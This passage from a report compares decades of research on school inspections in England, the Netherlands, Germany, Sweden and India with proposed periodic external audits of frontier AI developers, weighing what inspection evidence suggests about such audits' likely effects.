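# What school inspection research suggests about periodic external audits of AI developers

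## What are school inspections and audits of AI developers?

A school inspection is an external examination of a school, usually with a visit, by officials or contractors who report on its quality or on whether it obeys the law. The public body that carries out inspections is called an inspectorate. In *The unintended consequences of school inspection*, Jones, Tymms and colleagues trace the practice to the 1830s in England and to the eighteenth century in the Czech lands. Most European countries now have some system for holding schools to account, usually an inspectorate.

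Audits of AI developers are much newer than school inspections. In an audit, an outside party checks a developer's safety and security claims and practices, using information that the developer does not publish. Researchers have studied the effects of school inspection for decades but have barely begun to study the effects of AI audits, which is why this report compares the two.

### One inspection, from phone call to grade

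On 30 June 2008 three inspectors arrived at Brambleside Community Primary School in Kettering, in the English Midlands. The school had 302 pupils aged 4 to 11, more applicants than places and very few children from poor families. Its last inspection had been four years earlier. The inspectors came on behalf of Ofsted, the Office for Standards in Education, which has inspected England's state schools since the early 1990s. At that time Ofsted wrote the rules, contractors carried out most visits, and Ofsted checked the quality of their work.

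Under the rules that came in during 2005, schools generally had two working days' notice, according to *A new relationship with schools*, a conference presentation. *Diary of an OFSTED Inspection* describes one of the first visits under those rules, in September 2005, to Aslacton Primary in Norfolk, where its author, Turner, was head. The contractor rang on a Wednesday and the inspector came on the Monday. In between, the inspector read the school's self-evaluation form (its own account of its strengths and weaknesses) and asked for timetables, the development plan and the latest test results, but asked the school to produce nothing specially. Turner spent part of Friday going over the official data summary with advisers, because the inspector would use it too. Meanwhile, groundsmen cut the hedge, a cleaner stripped the hall floor, and assistants made sure every classroom had a display.

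Reading the data before a visit gives inspectors hypotheses to test. Under Ofsted's *Conducting school inspections* (2010), guidance for a slightly later version of the system, the lead inspector used the test results, the self-evaluation and the previous report to write a short briefing of "initial hypotheses". The school usually saw this briefing by four o'clock on the day before the visit.

At Aslacton the inspector watched lessons and gave the teachers feedback, met a governor, had lunch with pupils, talked to the school council and read files in a caravan that Turner had borrowed from a parent. The inspector took two crates of folders home that night. One of Ofsted's own staff inspectors joined on the second day, and at four in the afternoon they told the head their verdict. Ofsted's *Aslacton Primary School* page lists the published grade as good.

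Brambleside did worse in its two-day inspection, with an overall grade of inadequate (4), the lowest of the four grades Ofsted used. The others were outstanding (1), good (2) and satisfactory (3). Ofsted's *Brambleside Community Primary School Inspection report* (2008) shows that the school received all four grades for different parts of its work. The Reception classes, for the youngest children, were outstanding, pupils' personal development was good and leadership was satisfactory. The inspectors graded teaching, the curriculum and achievement inadequate because of problems in the classes for ages 7 to 11, where teachers talked for too long at the start of lessons and the most able pupils had work that was too easy.

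A 4 was a fail, and there were two kinds, which Ofsted's *The framework for school inspection* (2011) defines:

- **Special measures**, the severe kind, was for a school that was failing to give an acceptable education and whose leaders had not shown that they could put it right.
- **A notice to improve** was for a school that was failing but whose leaders had shown that capacity, or for one that was doing much worse than it reasonably should.

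Brambleside got a notice to improve. Its inspectors judged the school's capacity to improve satisfactory, which by definition ruled out special measures, the more severe category. Inspectors returned to Aslacton in November 2008, found an interim head in charge and put the school in special measures, according to Ofsted's *Inspection Report* on that visit.

Failing grades were fairly rare. The economist Iftikhar Hussain reports in Education Next's *The School Inspector Calls* (2013) that from September 2006 to July 2009, 13% of schools were rated outstanding, 48% good, 33% satisfactory and 6% inadequate. The inadequate schools received either a notice to improve (4.5% of all schools) or special measures (1.5%). A notice to improve brought more inspections and the threat of a downgrade. Special measures could bring a new head, new governors and extra resources. Test scores strongly influenced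 the grade but did not determine it, since about a quarter of the schools in the bottom quarter on national tests were still rated good or outstanding.

Ofsted's website dates the Brambleside report 9 September 2008. Inspectors went back in January, and Ofsted (2009) told the head that progress was satisfactory. The same letter has a telling detail: the local authority had been unaware of any problems at the school before the inspection. Ofsted's *Brambleside Community Primary School* page then lists a satisfactory grade in 2009, another fail in 2011 and a good in 2013. (England has changed the system since. Ofsted dropped the overall grade in September 2024, and a new guide for inspectors came into use in November 2025.)

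Other countries inspect differently. Swedish inspectors mainly check whether a school complies with the law, for example by giving all pupils equal access to education. They award no overall grade, but as of 2011 the Swedish inspectorate could impose sanctions on municipal schools and withdraw public money from independent ones. In Switzerland, each canton runs its own schools, and by 2011, 18 of the 21 German-speaking cantons had introduced inspection, in forms that emphasise communication with the school. Jones and colleagues call the Swiss systems "soft" because heads feel little pressure from them. They class England and the Netherlands as high-pressure systems, Sweden, Ireland and the Czech Republic as medium, and Switzerland and Austria as the lowest.

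### What inspection is for

Ofsted gave three reasons for inspecting schools: to inform parents who are choosing a school, to assure ministers and parliament that schools meet minimum standards, and to help schools improve. *The Evidence Base for School Inspection Frameworks* (Scheerens and Ehren, 2015) instead lists control, improvement and "liaison", in which inspectors pass on what they learn to others in the education system. A reasonable working list is control, improvement and information for the public.

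These purposes conflict. A school has to show the inspector its weaknesses to get help, but if it fears failing, it has a strong reason to hide them. The head faces this conflict when filling in the self-evaluation form, because an honest form gives the inspector a list of problems to investigate. Ofsted's rules reduced the conflict by counting an accurate self-evaluation towards the judgement on capacity to improve. Brambleside, which had already worked out that its mathematics was weak, kept a satisfactory grade on that judgement but still failed the inspection.

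Informing the public creates its own problems. Parents want one clear grade, but a school needs to know what is wrong in detail. Parents whose four-year-old was due to start at Brambleside that September would have seen the school graded "inadequate", even though its classes for four-year-olds were outstanding. A school can also lose pupils because of a public grade, so a head may reasonably treat the visit as an exam to pass, even if the inspector means it as advice.

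### What an audit of an AI developer is

This report covers frontier AI developers, which build general-purpose AI systems at or near the highest current level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cut-off at no more than a year behind the best. It defines an audit as verification and evaluation by an independent party with deep access to non-public information. Verification means checking whether a particular claim is true, such as the company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluation means assessing the company's systems and practices against relevant standards.

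Testing a single model is a smaller job than auditing its developer. A tester gives the model questions or tasks and records what it does. Even when done very well, this can reveal almost nothing about the company. It doesn't show whether a thief could copy the model, or whether managers pressure the safety team to sign off before a launch date. It may also miss systems that the company uses only internally. Brundage and colleagues argue that risk comes from the interaction of software, hardware and the way a company governs itself, so they want auditors to examine models, governance records and training processes, and to interview staff.

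The school equivalent of a model test is the exam that pupils sit. Inspectors read the exam results, but then they go into the classrooms and ask who is in charge. An audit stands in roughly the same relation to model testing. (At present outside assessors mostly work under private contracts, and developers have a good deal of influence over timing, scope and what comes out in public.)

School inspections and audits of AI developers are comparable because in both, an outsider comes periodically to judge something that is hard to see from outside, such as the quality of teaching or a company's care over safety. The people inside know roughly what the outsider will look for and how a bad verdict would hurt them, so they prepare. That preparation may or may not improve the school or company.

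Brundage and colleagues propose deep periodic assessments of things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, along with extra reviews after major events and automated monitoring of whatever changes from day to day. School inspection is a good model for the periodic assessments but a poor one for the monitoring.

### How researchers tell whether a visit made a difference

Different studies use different tests, so researchers usually report effects in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread around their average. On a test with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, a gain of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.5 points. Scheerens and Ehren note that a score one standard deviation above the average is at roughly the 84th percentile, meaning it is higher than about 84% of scores. A gain of 0.1 standard deviations would move a pupil from the middle to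 about the 54th percentile.

Comparing a school's scores before and after it fails an inspection gives a misleading estimate of the effect of failing, because an unusually bad (or good) result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. This tendency is called regression to the mean.

Suppose 100 schools are equally good, each with a true average of 60 marks. Each year, luck is equally likely to add 5 marks to a school's score or take 5 away. A low score might come from a weak year group or an illness going round in test week. In the first year, about 50 schools score 55, and the inspectorate fails them. The next year, about half of the failed schools score 55 and half score 65, so their average is back at 60. On average, they have gained 5 marks without any change in teaching, and the schools that passed have lost 5.

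Real schools differ in quality, and inspectors look at more than one year's scores, so the bounce is smaller in practice, but it is still a serious concern for England. Hussain's article in Education Next shows that a fall of 10 national percentile points in a school's test scores in the year before an inspection was associated with a rise of 3 percentage points in its chance of failing, compared with an overall failure rate of only 6%. Brambleside's test scores for eleven-year-olds fell in 2008, the year it failed, so some of its recovery to satisfactory in 2009 may have been due to chance.

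A randomised trial would avoid this problem. Researchers would draw lots to decide which schools to inspect. With enough schools, the inspected and uninspected schools would be alike on average, even in ways nobody thought to measure, so any bounce would be the same in both groups. Jones and colleagues could not run such a trial because several of the countries they studied require inspection by law.

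The next best thing is a natural experiment, in which chance or a rule creates comparable groups that are treated differently. Hussain found one in the English school calendar. Eleven-year-olds sat their national tests in the second week of May, and the results came out in mid-July. Schools that failed an inspection between September and November had months to react before the tests, while those that failed between mid-May and mid-July did so after their pupils had sat them. Brambleside, which failed on 1 July, would belong in the second group. Inspectors had the same information about past scores for both groups, so luck should have affected both groups' inspection results equally, and a difference in the May test results should come from what the early group did in response to failing.

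This depends on the autumn schools resembling the summer ones. Hussain found that the two groups had similar previous scores, previous inspection grades and shares of pupils on free school meals. But the design only compares schools that failed early with schools that failed late, so it doesn't show how either group would have done if they had passed.

Researchers can also compare schools just above and just below a pass mark, a method called regression discontinuity. These schools are probably much alike, and luck may have decided which of them passed. If their results later differ, the verdict is the likely cause. Jones and colleagues' English sample consisted of the 211 primary and 211 secondary schools that had scored closest to the threshold for a satisfactory grade in 2009/10. The method is weaker where inspectors can choose to pass a borderline school, since the schools on either side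 may then differ in ways that the inspectors noticed. It also measures the effect only on schools near the threshold, and much stronger or weaker schools might respond differently.

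## Do pupils learn more after an inspection?

Most schools pass their inspections, so the broadest test of inspection is whether pupils do better after a visit, whatever the verdict. Researchers' estimates from several countries range from a small loss to a sizeable gain, and most are small.

### Worse exam results in England

Rosenthal (2000), in *The cost of regulation in education*, found that exam results at English secondary schools dropped slightly when Ofsted inspected them. The drop was statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce one that large. The final version of the study, published in 2004, covered about 2,300 schools, according to Norgren (2024), in *Towards Evidence-Based School Accountability in Sweden*. Results were worse in the year of the visit, and there was no effect a year later. A plausible reason is that staff preparing for inspectors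 have less time to teach.

Rosenthal followed the same schools over several years, which controls for permanent differences between them, such as a selective intake, but not for changes within a school. If inspectors tended to arrive when a school was already getting worse, the decline would look like a result of the visit.

In *Do OFSTED inspections of secondary schools make a difference to GCSE results?*, Shaw, Newton and colleagues (2003) studied over 3,000 secondary schools that Ofsted inspected between 1992 and 1997. The teachers' magazine Tes reported the findings in *Ofsted 'makes results worse'*. At mixed comprehensives, the non-selective schools that most English pupils attend, the share of pupils who got five good grades at GCSE, the exams taken at 16, was about half a percentage point lower than expected. In a school with 200 pupils in the exam year, that is about one pupil. The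 effect persisted after the inspection year. At some less common types of school, including girls' comprehensives and mixed selective schools, results improved by up to 2 percentage points. The study could adjust only for observable differences between schools, so it is weaker than Rosenthal's.

Exam results can also fall for reasons outside the classroom. *Why a good Ofsted report can be bad for GCSE results* (2023), from ISER, a social research institute at the University of Essex, reports that parents spent less time helping with schoolwork when their child's school did better than expected in an inspection. Parents did not help more when a school did badly. A school's results could therefore fall after a good report even if its teaching was just as good as before.

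### The Dutch lottery

Jones and colleagues could not run a randomised trial, but the Dutch inspectorate unintentionally ran something close to one. Around 2000, it randomly selected some of the primary schools it inspected, because it wanted a representative picture of primary schools for its annual report.

*Do School Inspections Improve Primary School Performance?* (Luginbuhl, Webbink and de Wolf, 2007; published in a journal in 2009) used this to study the scores of about 720,000 pupils in 6,230 schools from 1999 to 2003. The pupils, who were around 12 and in their last year of primary school, took the Cito, a multiple-choice test that helps decide what kind of secondary school they go to. Some schools had an inspection of about one day, and others had one of two to three days.

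Luginbuhl and colleagues first looked at all the inspections together. They compared the change in a school's scores after a visit with the change over the same years at schools that had no visit. Then they looked separately at schools the inspectorate had picked at random between 1999 and 2001. The table gives the estimated effects as percentages of a standard deviation.

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
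|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total score, all inspections | 1.9 | 2.3 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| Total score, schools picked by lot | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.0 | no data |
| Arithmetic, all inspections | 2.7 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Arithmetic, schools picked by lot | 0.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | no data |

The usual summary of this study is that inspection raises scores by 2 to 3 percent of a standard deviation, which would move a pupil from the middle of the range to about the 51st percentile. That figure covers all inspections in the first two years. The gains at the schools picked by lot were smaller, and only the arithmetic gain after two years was significant. With fifteen such estimates (five scores over three years), about one significant result would be expected by chance. But the other schools also gained most in arithmetic, so the result may not be a fluke.

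Luginbuhl and colleagues regard the two sets of results as consistent, and attribute the weak lottery results to the small number of schools. This is only partly convincing. The lottery estimate for the total score after one year has a standard error of 0.8, so the true effect could reasonably lie between about −1.1 and 2.1. That range includes the estimate of 1.9 for all inspections. But every school in the lottery had the longer kind of inspection, and the estimate for all longer inspections is 2.8, which is outside the range.

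Luginbuhl and colleagues suggest that the schools inspectors chose for themselves gained more because they had more room to improve. Regression to the mean may also explain the larger gains. Schools that had the longer inspection had slightly lower scores than average, and some of them may just have had a bad year. Comparing each school with itself removes the effect of permanent differences between schools, but not of a temporary dip.

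The same problem also affects the finding that longer inspections do more good than short ones (2.8 against 1.7 after one year). At schools chosen at random, the longer inspections produced a smaller gain than the short inspections did elsewhere.

Even a tiny gain could be worth having if inspection is cheap. Luginbuhl and colleagues compare inspection with an experiment in Tennessee that cut classes by seven pupils for four years and raised scores by 10 to 20 percent of a standard deviation. Cutting classes that much means employing about a third more teachers, whereas an inspection takes a few days and a report. The comparison is reasonable, but it includes only the inspectors' time and leaves out the hours teachers spend preparing. If Rosenthal is right, that preparation lowers exam results.

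### A large gain in Hamburg, and a muddle in Sweden

The most encouraging results come from Hamburg. The city has inspected up to 80 schools a year since 2006, also chosen at random, and it gives each school its report without publishing it. Pietsch, Janke and Mohr (2014), in *Führt Schulinspektion zu besseren Schülerleistungen?* ("Does school inspection lead to better pupil performance?"), used a method called difference-in-differences. If scores rise by 5 points at inspected schools and by 3 at comparison schools, the estimated effect of inspection is 2 points.

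One of two comparisons used results from the Abitur, the German school-leaving exam, at 21 schools inspected in 2009 and 17 inspected in 2011. Between the 2010 and 2011 exams, the first group gained 0.24 points in German and 0.18 in mathematics relative to the second, on a scale from 0 to 15. But a school's own teachers mark the Abitur, so inspection may have changed the marking rather than the learning.

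Pietsch and colleagues trust their other comparison more, because it used tests that outsiders ran and marked. It followed pupils at 11 schools inspected in 2007 and 23 inspected in 2009, from the end of their eighth school year to the end of their tenth. Reading scores rose 5.4 points more at the first group of schools than at the second. That is 18% of the scale's standard deviation of 30, or about 80% of what a pupil normally learns in a year at that age. There was practically no difference in mathematics.

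There is reason to doubt that one visit was worth most of a school year in reading. That would be about ten times the Dutch effect, from a system that publishes nothing. Eleven schools is a small group, and a new reading programme at two or three of them could shift the average a good deal. Pupils also sat the second test in June 2009, and the comparison schools were inspected in that same calendar year, so some of them were probably preparing for inspectors or recovering from a visit. If a visit temporarily lowers scores, as it seemed to in England, part of Hamburg's gain may be a dip at the comparison schools.

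Comparing subjects doesn't help much either. American research on school accountability and the Dutch study both show the largest gains in mathematics. Norgren reports the usual explanation, that pupils learn mathematics mostly in the classroom and so depend more on what the school does. But in Hamburg the gains were larger in reading and German.

Norgren's own study follows Swedish schools for longer than the others do. It covers 800 municipal schools from 2013 to 2022, 85 of which were inspected in 2017 or the spring of 2018, so it can measure effects over six years, counting the year of the visit. Inspectors chose schools that looked risky based on surveys, results and complaints, so the inspected schools were worse off to begin with. To account for this, Norgren reconstructed the inspectorate's risk criteria and gave more weight to uninspected schools that resembled the inspected ones.

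Norgren's main analysis produced two significant effects:

- Grades were 0.24 standard deviations higher in 2021. Sweden had cancelled its national tests that year because of Covid-19, and teachers normally use those tests as a benchmark, so inspected schools may simply have marked more generously.
- Mathematics test scores were 0.23 standard deviations higher in 2022, about five years after the visits. This is harder to explain away, because the national tests were back.

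The mathematics result is fragile, however. It was no longer significant when Norgren left out schools that opened or closed during the period, or when he treated the 2017 and 2018 visits separately. At schools that teach only the last three years of compulsory education, pupils who took the 2022 test had not yet arrived when the inspectors came, though they could still have benefited from a lasting improvement in the school. The estimated gain was larger at schools with a wider age range, but the difference was not significant.

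In some versions of the analysis, scores in mathematics or English fell by about 0.3 standard deviations in the year of the visit. This fits Rosenthal's finding, but the fall was not significant in the main analysis, and Norgren concludes that the overall effect was negligible. One reason may be that Swedish inspections focus on legal compliance, and a school can break record-keeping rules and still teach algebra well.

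### Do staff notice a difference?

A school might change how it works long before its test scores change. To look for such changes, Gaertner, Wurster and Pant (2014) surveyed heads and teachers in Berlin and Brandenburg over the course of a year. *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* (2024) reports that staff described their school's quality in much the same way whether or not it had been inspected. A year is a short time for a school to reorganise itself. Staff may also misjudge their own school, but one would expect their errors to make an inspected school look better, if anything.

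English schools gave a more positive account. Tes' *Frequent inspections improve schools, says study* describes research at Durham University in which schools that Ofsted monitored more closely reported spending significantly more time on raising standards. But heads who expect another visit have a strong incentive to report this. Closer monitoring also tends to follow a weak verdict, so the comparison partly measures the effect of the verdict.

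### What the 58 percent means

Hofer, Holzberger and Reiss (2020) reviewed research on school inspection at the Technical University of Munich. *Forschungssynthesen an der TU München* (Hofer, 2019), a conference presentation, describes their method. They screened 5,287 studies published between January 1990 and April 2018 and kept 30. To be included, a study had to use a control or comparison group, or at least report a correlation between inspection and some outcome. They sorted the results into 25 outcomes, including test scores, teaching methods and staff wellbeing.

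Norgren reports that 58 percent of the effects in the review were not significantly different from zero. But counting significant results is a poor way to judge whether inspection works, because a small study can fail to detect a real effect.

Suppose that inspection raises scores by 0.02 standard deviations, roughly the Dutch figure, and that 25 teams study it, each with a standard error of 0.02. A result normally counts as significant if it is about two standard errors from zero, so a team needs an estimate of about 0.04, double the true effect. On average, only four of the 25 teams would get a significant positive result. A reviewer who simply counted significant results would conclude that the other 84 percent of the studies showed "no effect". Averaging the 25 estimates instead would reduce the standard error to 0.004, making the effect easy to detect because it would be five standard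 errors from zero.

The count can also mislead in inspection's favour. In the review, 42 percent of results were significant, which isn't good evidence that inspection works, even though only about 5 percent would be significant if inspection did nothing and every study were sound. The 42 percent includes harmful effects as well as helpful ones, and some of the studies could only show a correlation. It also includes outcomes that have little to do with learning, such as how highly staff rate the inspection itself. And a count gives a gain of 0.02 the same weight as a gain of 0.2.

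Averaging would be better, but it requires studies that measure the same thing, and with 30 articles spread over 25 outcomes, few do. The team's verbal conclusions are probably more useful than the percentage. TUM's *New review published in the journal Studies in Educational Evaluation* reports no strong indication that inspection improves pupils' performance, but does report potential for enforcing policy. Elsewhere, TUM describes the contribution to school improvement as "rather small". Hofer's presentation links inspection to better results on tests of the skills that official standards emphasise, but also to narrower teaching, which is a less desirable way to improve results.

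The answer also seems to depend on the researcher's method. Pietsch and colleagues list six earlier studies of inspection and pupil performance. Four had neither a random sample nor a statistical correction for how inspectors chose schools, and three of those found that inspection harmed performance. Neither the negative English results from the 1990s nor the one positive study among the four deserves much weight.

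### The effect of expecting an inspector

Defenders of inspection can accept all of these results and still argue that it works. Their best argument is that the studies measure the effect of a visit, whereas much of the benefit may come from deterrence, with schools changing their behaviour because they expect a visit. The same argument matters for AI audits, since part of the case for them is that developers will take more care if they know an outsider will check.

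If the prospect of inspection made every head in a country watch more lessons and deal with weak teaching sooner, scores might rise everywhere by, say, 0.1 standard deviations. A researcher who compared schools inspected this year with schools due for inspection next year would find no difference, because both groups expect inspectors and so both have the extra 0.1. The researcher would report that inspection has no effect, even though abolishing it would lower scores by 0.1.

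Luginbuhl and colleagues say that they did not study the effect of the inspectorate's existence, and Norgren gives a similar warning. Random selection doesn't isolate that effect, because schools that aren't selected know they could be next. The problem can get worse with time. In Hamburg, a school that had not yet had its first inspection became more likely to get one each year, so it had a growing reason to improve in advance. Pietsch and colleagues, who point this out, tried to limit the problem by comparing schools inspected at different times, but they could not rule out that announcing an inspection was enough to cause change.

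Schools may act before the inspectors arrive. *Exploring and explaining the effects of being inspected*, a set of case studies in Flanders, describes staff reflecting on the quality of their teaching before the visit. They learned little new from the inspection itself, and schools with a good report took almost no concrete action in the four months afterwards. If that is typical, a comparison that starts on the day of the visit would miss any effects of the preparation.

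To measure the deterrent effect properly, researchers would need to vary whether schools expect an inspection, not just whether they receive one. An inspectorate could randomly choose half of its schools and tell them to expect inspectors within a year, promise the other half no inspection for five years, and then compare test scores before making any visits. The experiment would be simple to run, though politicians might not like the promise.

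Governments sometimes vary the threat of inspection unintentionally. Sweden abolished school inspection in 1990 and brought it back in 2003. Swiss cantons adopted it at different times, so a researcher with a common test could compare early and late adopters, and the result would include the deterrent effect. But governments seldom change inspection alone. Several countries modernised it as part of wider reforms after poor results in international tests, and it would be hard to tell which reform had affected pupils' learning.

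A more precise case comes from England, where schools graded outstanding were exempt from routine inspection until recently, as *The strengths and limitations of using quantitative data to inform school inspections* mentions. Researchers could compare schools that only just got the grade with schools that only just missed it, to see whether standards fell without the threat of inspection. But an outstanding grade may also attract different pupils, and according to ISER a good report can lead parents to help less at home. The end of the exemption might be a better test, because the schools still had the same grade when they learned that inspectors could come back.

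The closest existing evidence comes from the United States, where schools are usually judged by test scores, without inspectors. Norgren cites a 2011 review by Figlio and Loeb, which put the effects of such systems at between 0 and 0.2 standard deviations. Hanushek and Raymond (2005) found gains only where the system attached real consequences to the results. Research on whole systems can pick up the effect of the threat, so these figures suggest that the threat may matter more than a single visit. But schools in these systems could raise their scores by teaching to the test or by cheating.

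The evidence on inspection itself is mostly opinion. Altrichter and Kemethofer (2015) surveyed heads in seven countries and found that those who felt more pressure from inspection said they paid more attention to its standards and did more to improve their schools. The Institute for Government's *Ofsted* (2023) reports that 83% of school leaders in England who answered a recent set of post-inspection surveys agreed that the benefits of their inspection outweighed any negative outcomes. The paper, from a London think tank, argues for reforming inspection rather than scrapping it. Heads know their schools well, so their answers are some evidence that inspection helps. But conscientious heads may feel more pressure and also work harder to improve their schools, whether or not they are inspected, and a survey of people who already work under inspection can't show what they would do without it.

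The deterrent effect could also be harmful. A head who expects inspectors every few years may keep the paperwork ready for them the whole time. If that takes teachers away from teaching, it does so at every school in the country, so these comparisons would miss the harm too.

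## Does it matter what follows the verdict?

Averages over all inspected schools mix those that passed with those that failed, and a school that passes has much less reason to act on its report. If the 6% or so of English schools that failed had each raised their scores by 0.1 standard deviations while the other 94% had not changed, the average gain would have been 0.006 standard deviations, far too small for studies like the Dutch one to detect. So a tiny average effect is compatible with a large effect on the schools where inspectors found serious problems.

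Researchers have looked for that larger effect in England, where failing verdicts are public and inspectors return to check on the schools. Others have run trials in India and Tanzania to test inspections that carried no formal penalty.

### Schools that failed in the autumn

*Subjective Performance Evaluation in the Public Sector* (Hussain, 2015) compares English primary schools that failed inspection in the autumn with others that failed in the summer, too late to affect that year's May test results. The autumn schools had up to eight months to respond before the tests. The comparison covers the school years 2005–06 to 2008–09.

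Hussain reports in Education Next that pupils at the autumn schools scored 0.12 standard deviations higher in mathematics and 0.07 to 0.09 higher in English. Hussain estimates that these gains equal between a third and a half of a year's ordinary teaching. They are several times larger than the usual Dutch figure for inspections in general.

The comparison could be biased because the summer schools may not have been having a normal year. Schools generally had one inspection every three to six years, so a head who had not seen an inspector for five years could guess that a visit was close. If staff at those schools spent the spring preparing paperwork, their May scores would be a little low and the autumn schools would look better than they should. If staff taught harder because they expected a visit, the autumn schools would look worse than they should. I expect either effect to be small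 next to 0.12, but nobody has measured it.

### Did the pupils really learn more?

A head teacher whose school has just failed an inspection urgently needs better test results. Good teaching is only one way to get them, and Hussain looked for evidence of three others.

One is to keep weak pupils away from the test. If schools had done this, the pupils who did sit it would have had stronger records than those at the summer schools. Hussain adjusted for pupils' scores at age seven, special needs, eligibility for free lunches, first language, ethnicity, month of birth and neighbourhood poverty, and the estimated gains hardly changed. This makes large-scale removal unlikely. However, the adjustment only covers what is in the records, and schools could also have chosen whom to remove using teachers' knowledge of which children had fallen behind since they were seven.

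Schools could also concentrate on borderline pupils. The government's main target was the percentage of eleven-year-olds who reached a standard called Level 4, so an hour spent on a child just below it was worth more to the school than an hour spent on a child far below or far above. Hussain therefore split the pupils by their earlier scores:

| Earlier score | Gain in mathematics | Gain in English |
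|---|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Middle half | 0.10 to 0.12 | 0.08 to 0.10 |
| Top quarter | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The weakest pupils gained most, and Hussain suggests that their teachers had been making less effort before, because poorer parents are less able to judge the teaching and complain about it. That may be right, but most eleven-year-olds reached Level 4 in those years, so the borderline was well below the middle of the range, and some pupils in the bottom quarter must have been close to it. The results therefore rule out a school that abandoned its weakest pupils to help average ones, but not one that drilled the pupils just short of Level 4. It is more reassuring that the top quarter, who would have reached Level 4 anyway, did not lose ground.

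Finally, Hussain checked whether the gains persisted, since the benefit of cramming should wear off quickly. At age 14, three years after leaving primary school, the pupils were still 0.05 standard deviations ahead in mathematics and English. About half of the gain had disappeared, but Hussain notes that gains in test scores tend to fade even when nobody had a reason to inflate them.

None of these checks can show what the schools gave up. Suppose a school fails its inspection in October, drops history and music until May, and spends the time on arithmetic and reading. It removes nobody from the test. Its weakest pupils, who had most to learn, gain most, and they are still slightly better at arithmetic when they are 14. This school would pass all three checks, but it would still plainly be teaching to the test. Hussain's evidence that the pupils learned more mathematics and English is good,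 but it doesn't show that they had a better education overall.

### Schools that only just failed

Hussain's comparison leaves out schools that passed. Allen and Burgess (2012), in *How should we treat under-performing schools?*, included them by comparing English secondary schools on either side of the pass mark.

Ofsted had no numerical pass mark, so Allen and Burgess had to construct one. Inspectors graded between 19 and 65 aspects of a school, depending on the year, and then used their discretion to reach an overall verdict. For each year, Allen and Burgess worked out how well the shares of "unsatisfactory" and "satisfactory" grades predicted a fail, which gave every school a score. Their preferred comparison is between the 200 failing schools with the best scores and the 200 passing schools with the worst.

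Two years after the inspection, GCSE results at the schools that had narrowly failed had risen by 0.10 standard deviations (standard error 0.024) relative to results at the schools that had narrowly passed. That is equivalent to one grade higher in one or two of a pupil's best eight subjects. There was little difference after one year, and the gain after three years was about the same as after two, or slightly larger.

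This timing supports the claim that failing an inspection led schools to improve. GCSE courses last two years, so a school that changes its teaching after an inspection can't do much for pupils already halfway through. If the failing schools had just been unlucky in the year before the visit, their results should have recovered straight away.

Secondary schools can also improve their results by entering pupils for easier subjects. That can't fully explain the gains Allen and Burgess found, because results also improved in English and mathematics, which every pupil has to take. Lower-ability pupils gained little, while those in the middle and at the top gained about equally, the reverse of what Hussain found in primary schools. League tables for secondary schools counted the pupils who got five good grades, so heads had a reason to concentrate on those who could reach that threshold, although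 that doesn't explain the gains at the top.

Luck may not have decided which schools passed. An inspector who has already decided to pass a school may raise its marks on a few of the separate aspects to match. Allen and Burgess checked that no single aspect decided the verdict, but inspectors could still have raised the marks on several.

Parents may also account for a little of the gap. Greaves and colleagues at ISER found that parents help their children less after an unexpectedly good report. If parents at a weak school expected it to fail, a bare pass might have led them to help less. Results at the passing schools would then have slipped, and the failing schools would seem to have gained by comparison. Extra help at home probably didn't produce the gains at failing schools, since the same research found no increase in help after a bad report.

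The most useful part of the study for anyone designing an inspection system may be its description of what happened to these schools. Nearly all got a notice to improve, the milder kind of fail, which the local press usually reported. The school had ten working days to send Ofsted a revised plan. Ofsted carried out a monitoring inspection six to eight months after the report and a full inspection after about a year. It also invited the head to an optional seminar. The school faced no restrictions on how it operated. Allen and Burgess call this treatment "neither strongly punitive nor strongly supportive" and think the stigma mattered most to heads and governors.

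These schools were also more likely to recover than those in special measures, so the result may not hold for the more severe fail rating.

### An inspection with nothing behind it

The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh tried a fairly similar programme without a failing verdict. The state government developed it with Ark, a London education charity, and drew on Ofsted's methods, which it adapted heavily after piloting them in 100 schools. Muralidharan and Singh (2020), in *Improving Public Sector Management at Scale?*, tested the programme in a randomised trial that was unusually large for education research. They randomly assigned 51 of 153 administrative clusters of schools to the programme, which put 1,774 schools in it and left 3,661 as a comparison group.

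In September 2014 a local official and an outside assessor, such as a retired head, visited each school and rated it in seven areas, including teaching, management and test results. The school then got a three- or four-page improvement plan that named one person to carry out each action and another to check it. Local officials were supposed to return every three months to review progress and set new targets. Senior officials could read all the ratings and plans online. The government wanted cooperation, so it attached no penalties for teachers or heads to a low rating.

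The assessments were good. Inspectors completed them in 93% of the schools and found that 91% fell short of the expected standard, which suggests that they weren't lenient with the staff. Schools with higher ratings later got better test scores than others with the same past results, and their teachers were absent less often.

Almost nothing changed afterwards. Officials did not visit the schools more often or stay longer, and the parent committees that were supposed to press for improvement were no more active than those at schools outside the programme. On unannounced visits over the following year, the researchers' staff found about a third of teachers absent, both in the programme and outside it. Teachers in the programme were no more likely to use textbooks or check homework. Independent tests in Hindi and mathematics about 18 months after the launch showed no gain, and neither did the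 state's own tests.

The trial was large enough to rule out a gain of more than about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations. It could have missed an effect as small as the Dutch one, and possibly one as large as Hussain's in English. But any gain it missed would be hard to explain, since the teachers were doing nothing differently.

### Why officials thought it had worked

The government extended the programme anyway. When Muralidharan and Singh presented their results, officials had already planned to take it to about 25,000 schools in the state in late 2016. Muralidharan and Singh also studied this expansion, by matching schools in the programme with similar schools outside it, and again found no effect on learning. A similar but less intensive national programme, for which Madhya Pradesh served as a "forerunner", has since reached over 600,000 schools.

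The evidence available to officials in the state capital looked good. Inspectors had visited nearly every school, the ratings varied sensibly and the plans were on the website. By the standards of a large bureaucracy, that is a well-run project, and many public programmes fail long before they get that far. But nothing on the website showed whether teachers were turning up. To find that out, someone had to visit the schools unannounced and count them.

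Teachers and local officials, however, described the programme in interviews as a data collection exercise. As far as they were concerned, it ended when they filed the improvement plan, and its main effect on them was more paperwork.

Muralidharan and Singh add that copying a respected foreign model can make a government look serious about reform whether or not the model works. This is plausible, though hard to test. Their data are more relevant to a simpler explanation, that the government measured inspections and assumed improvement would follow.

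### Somebody asks again

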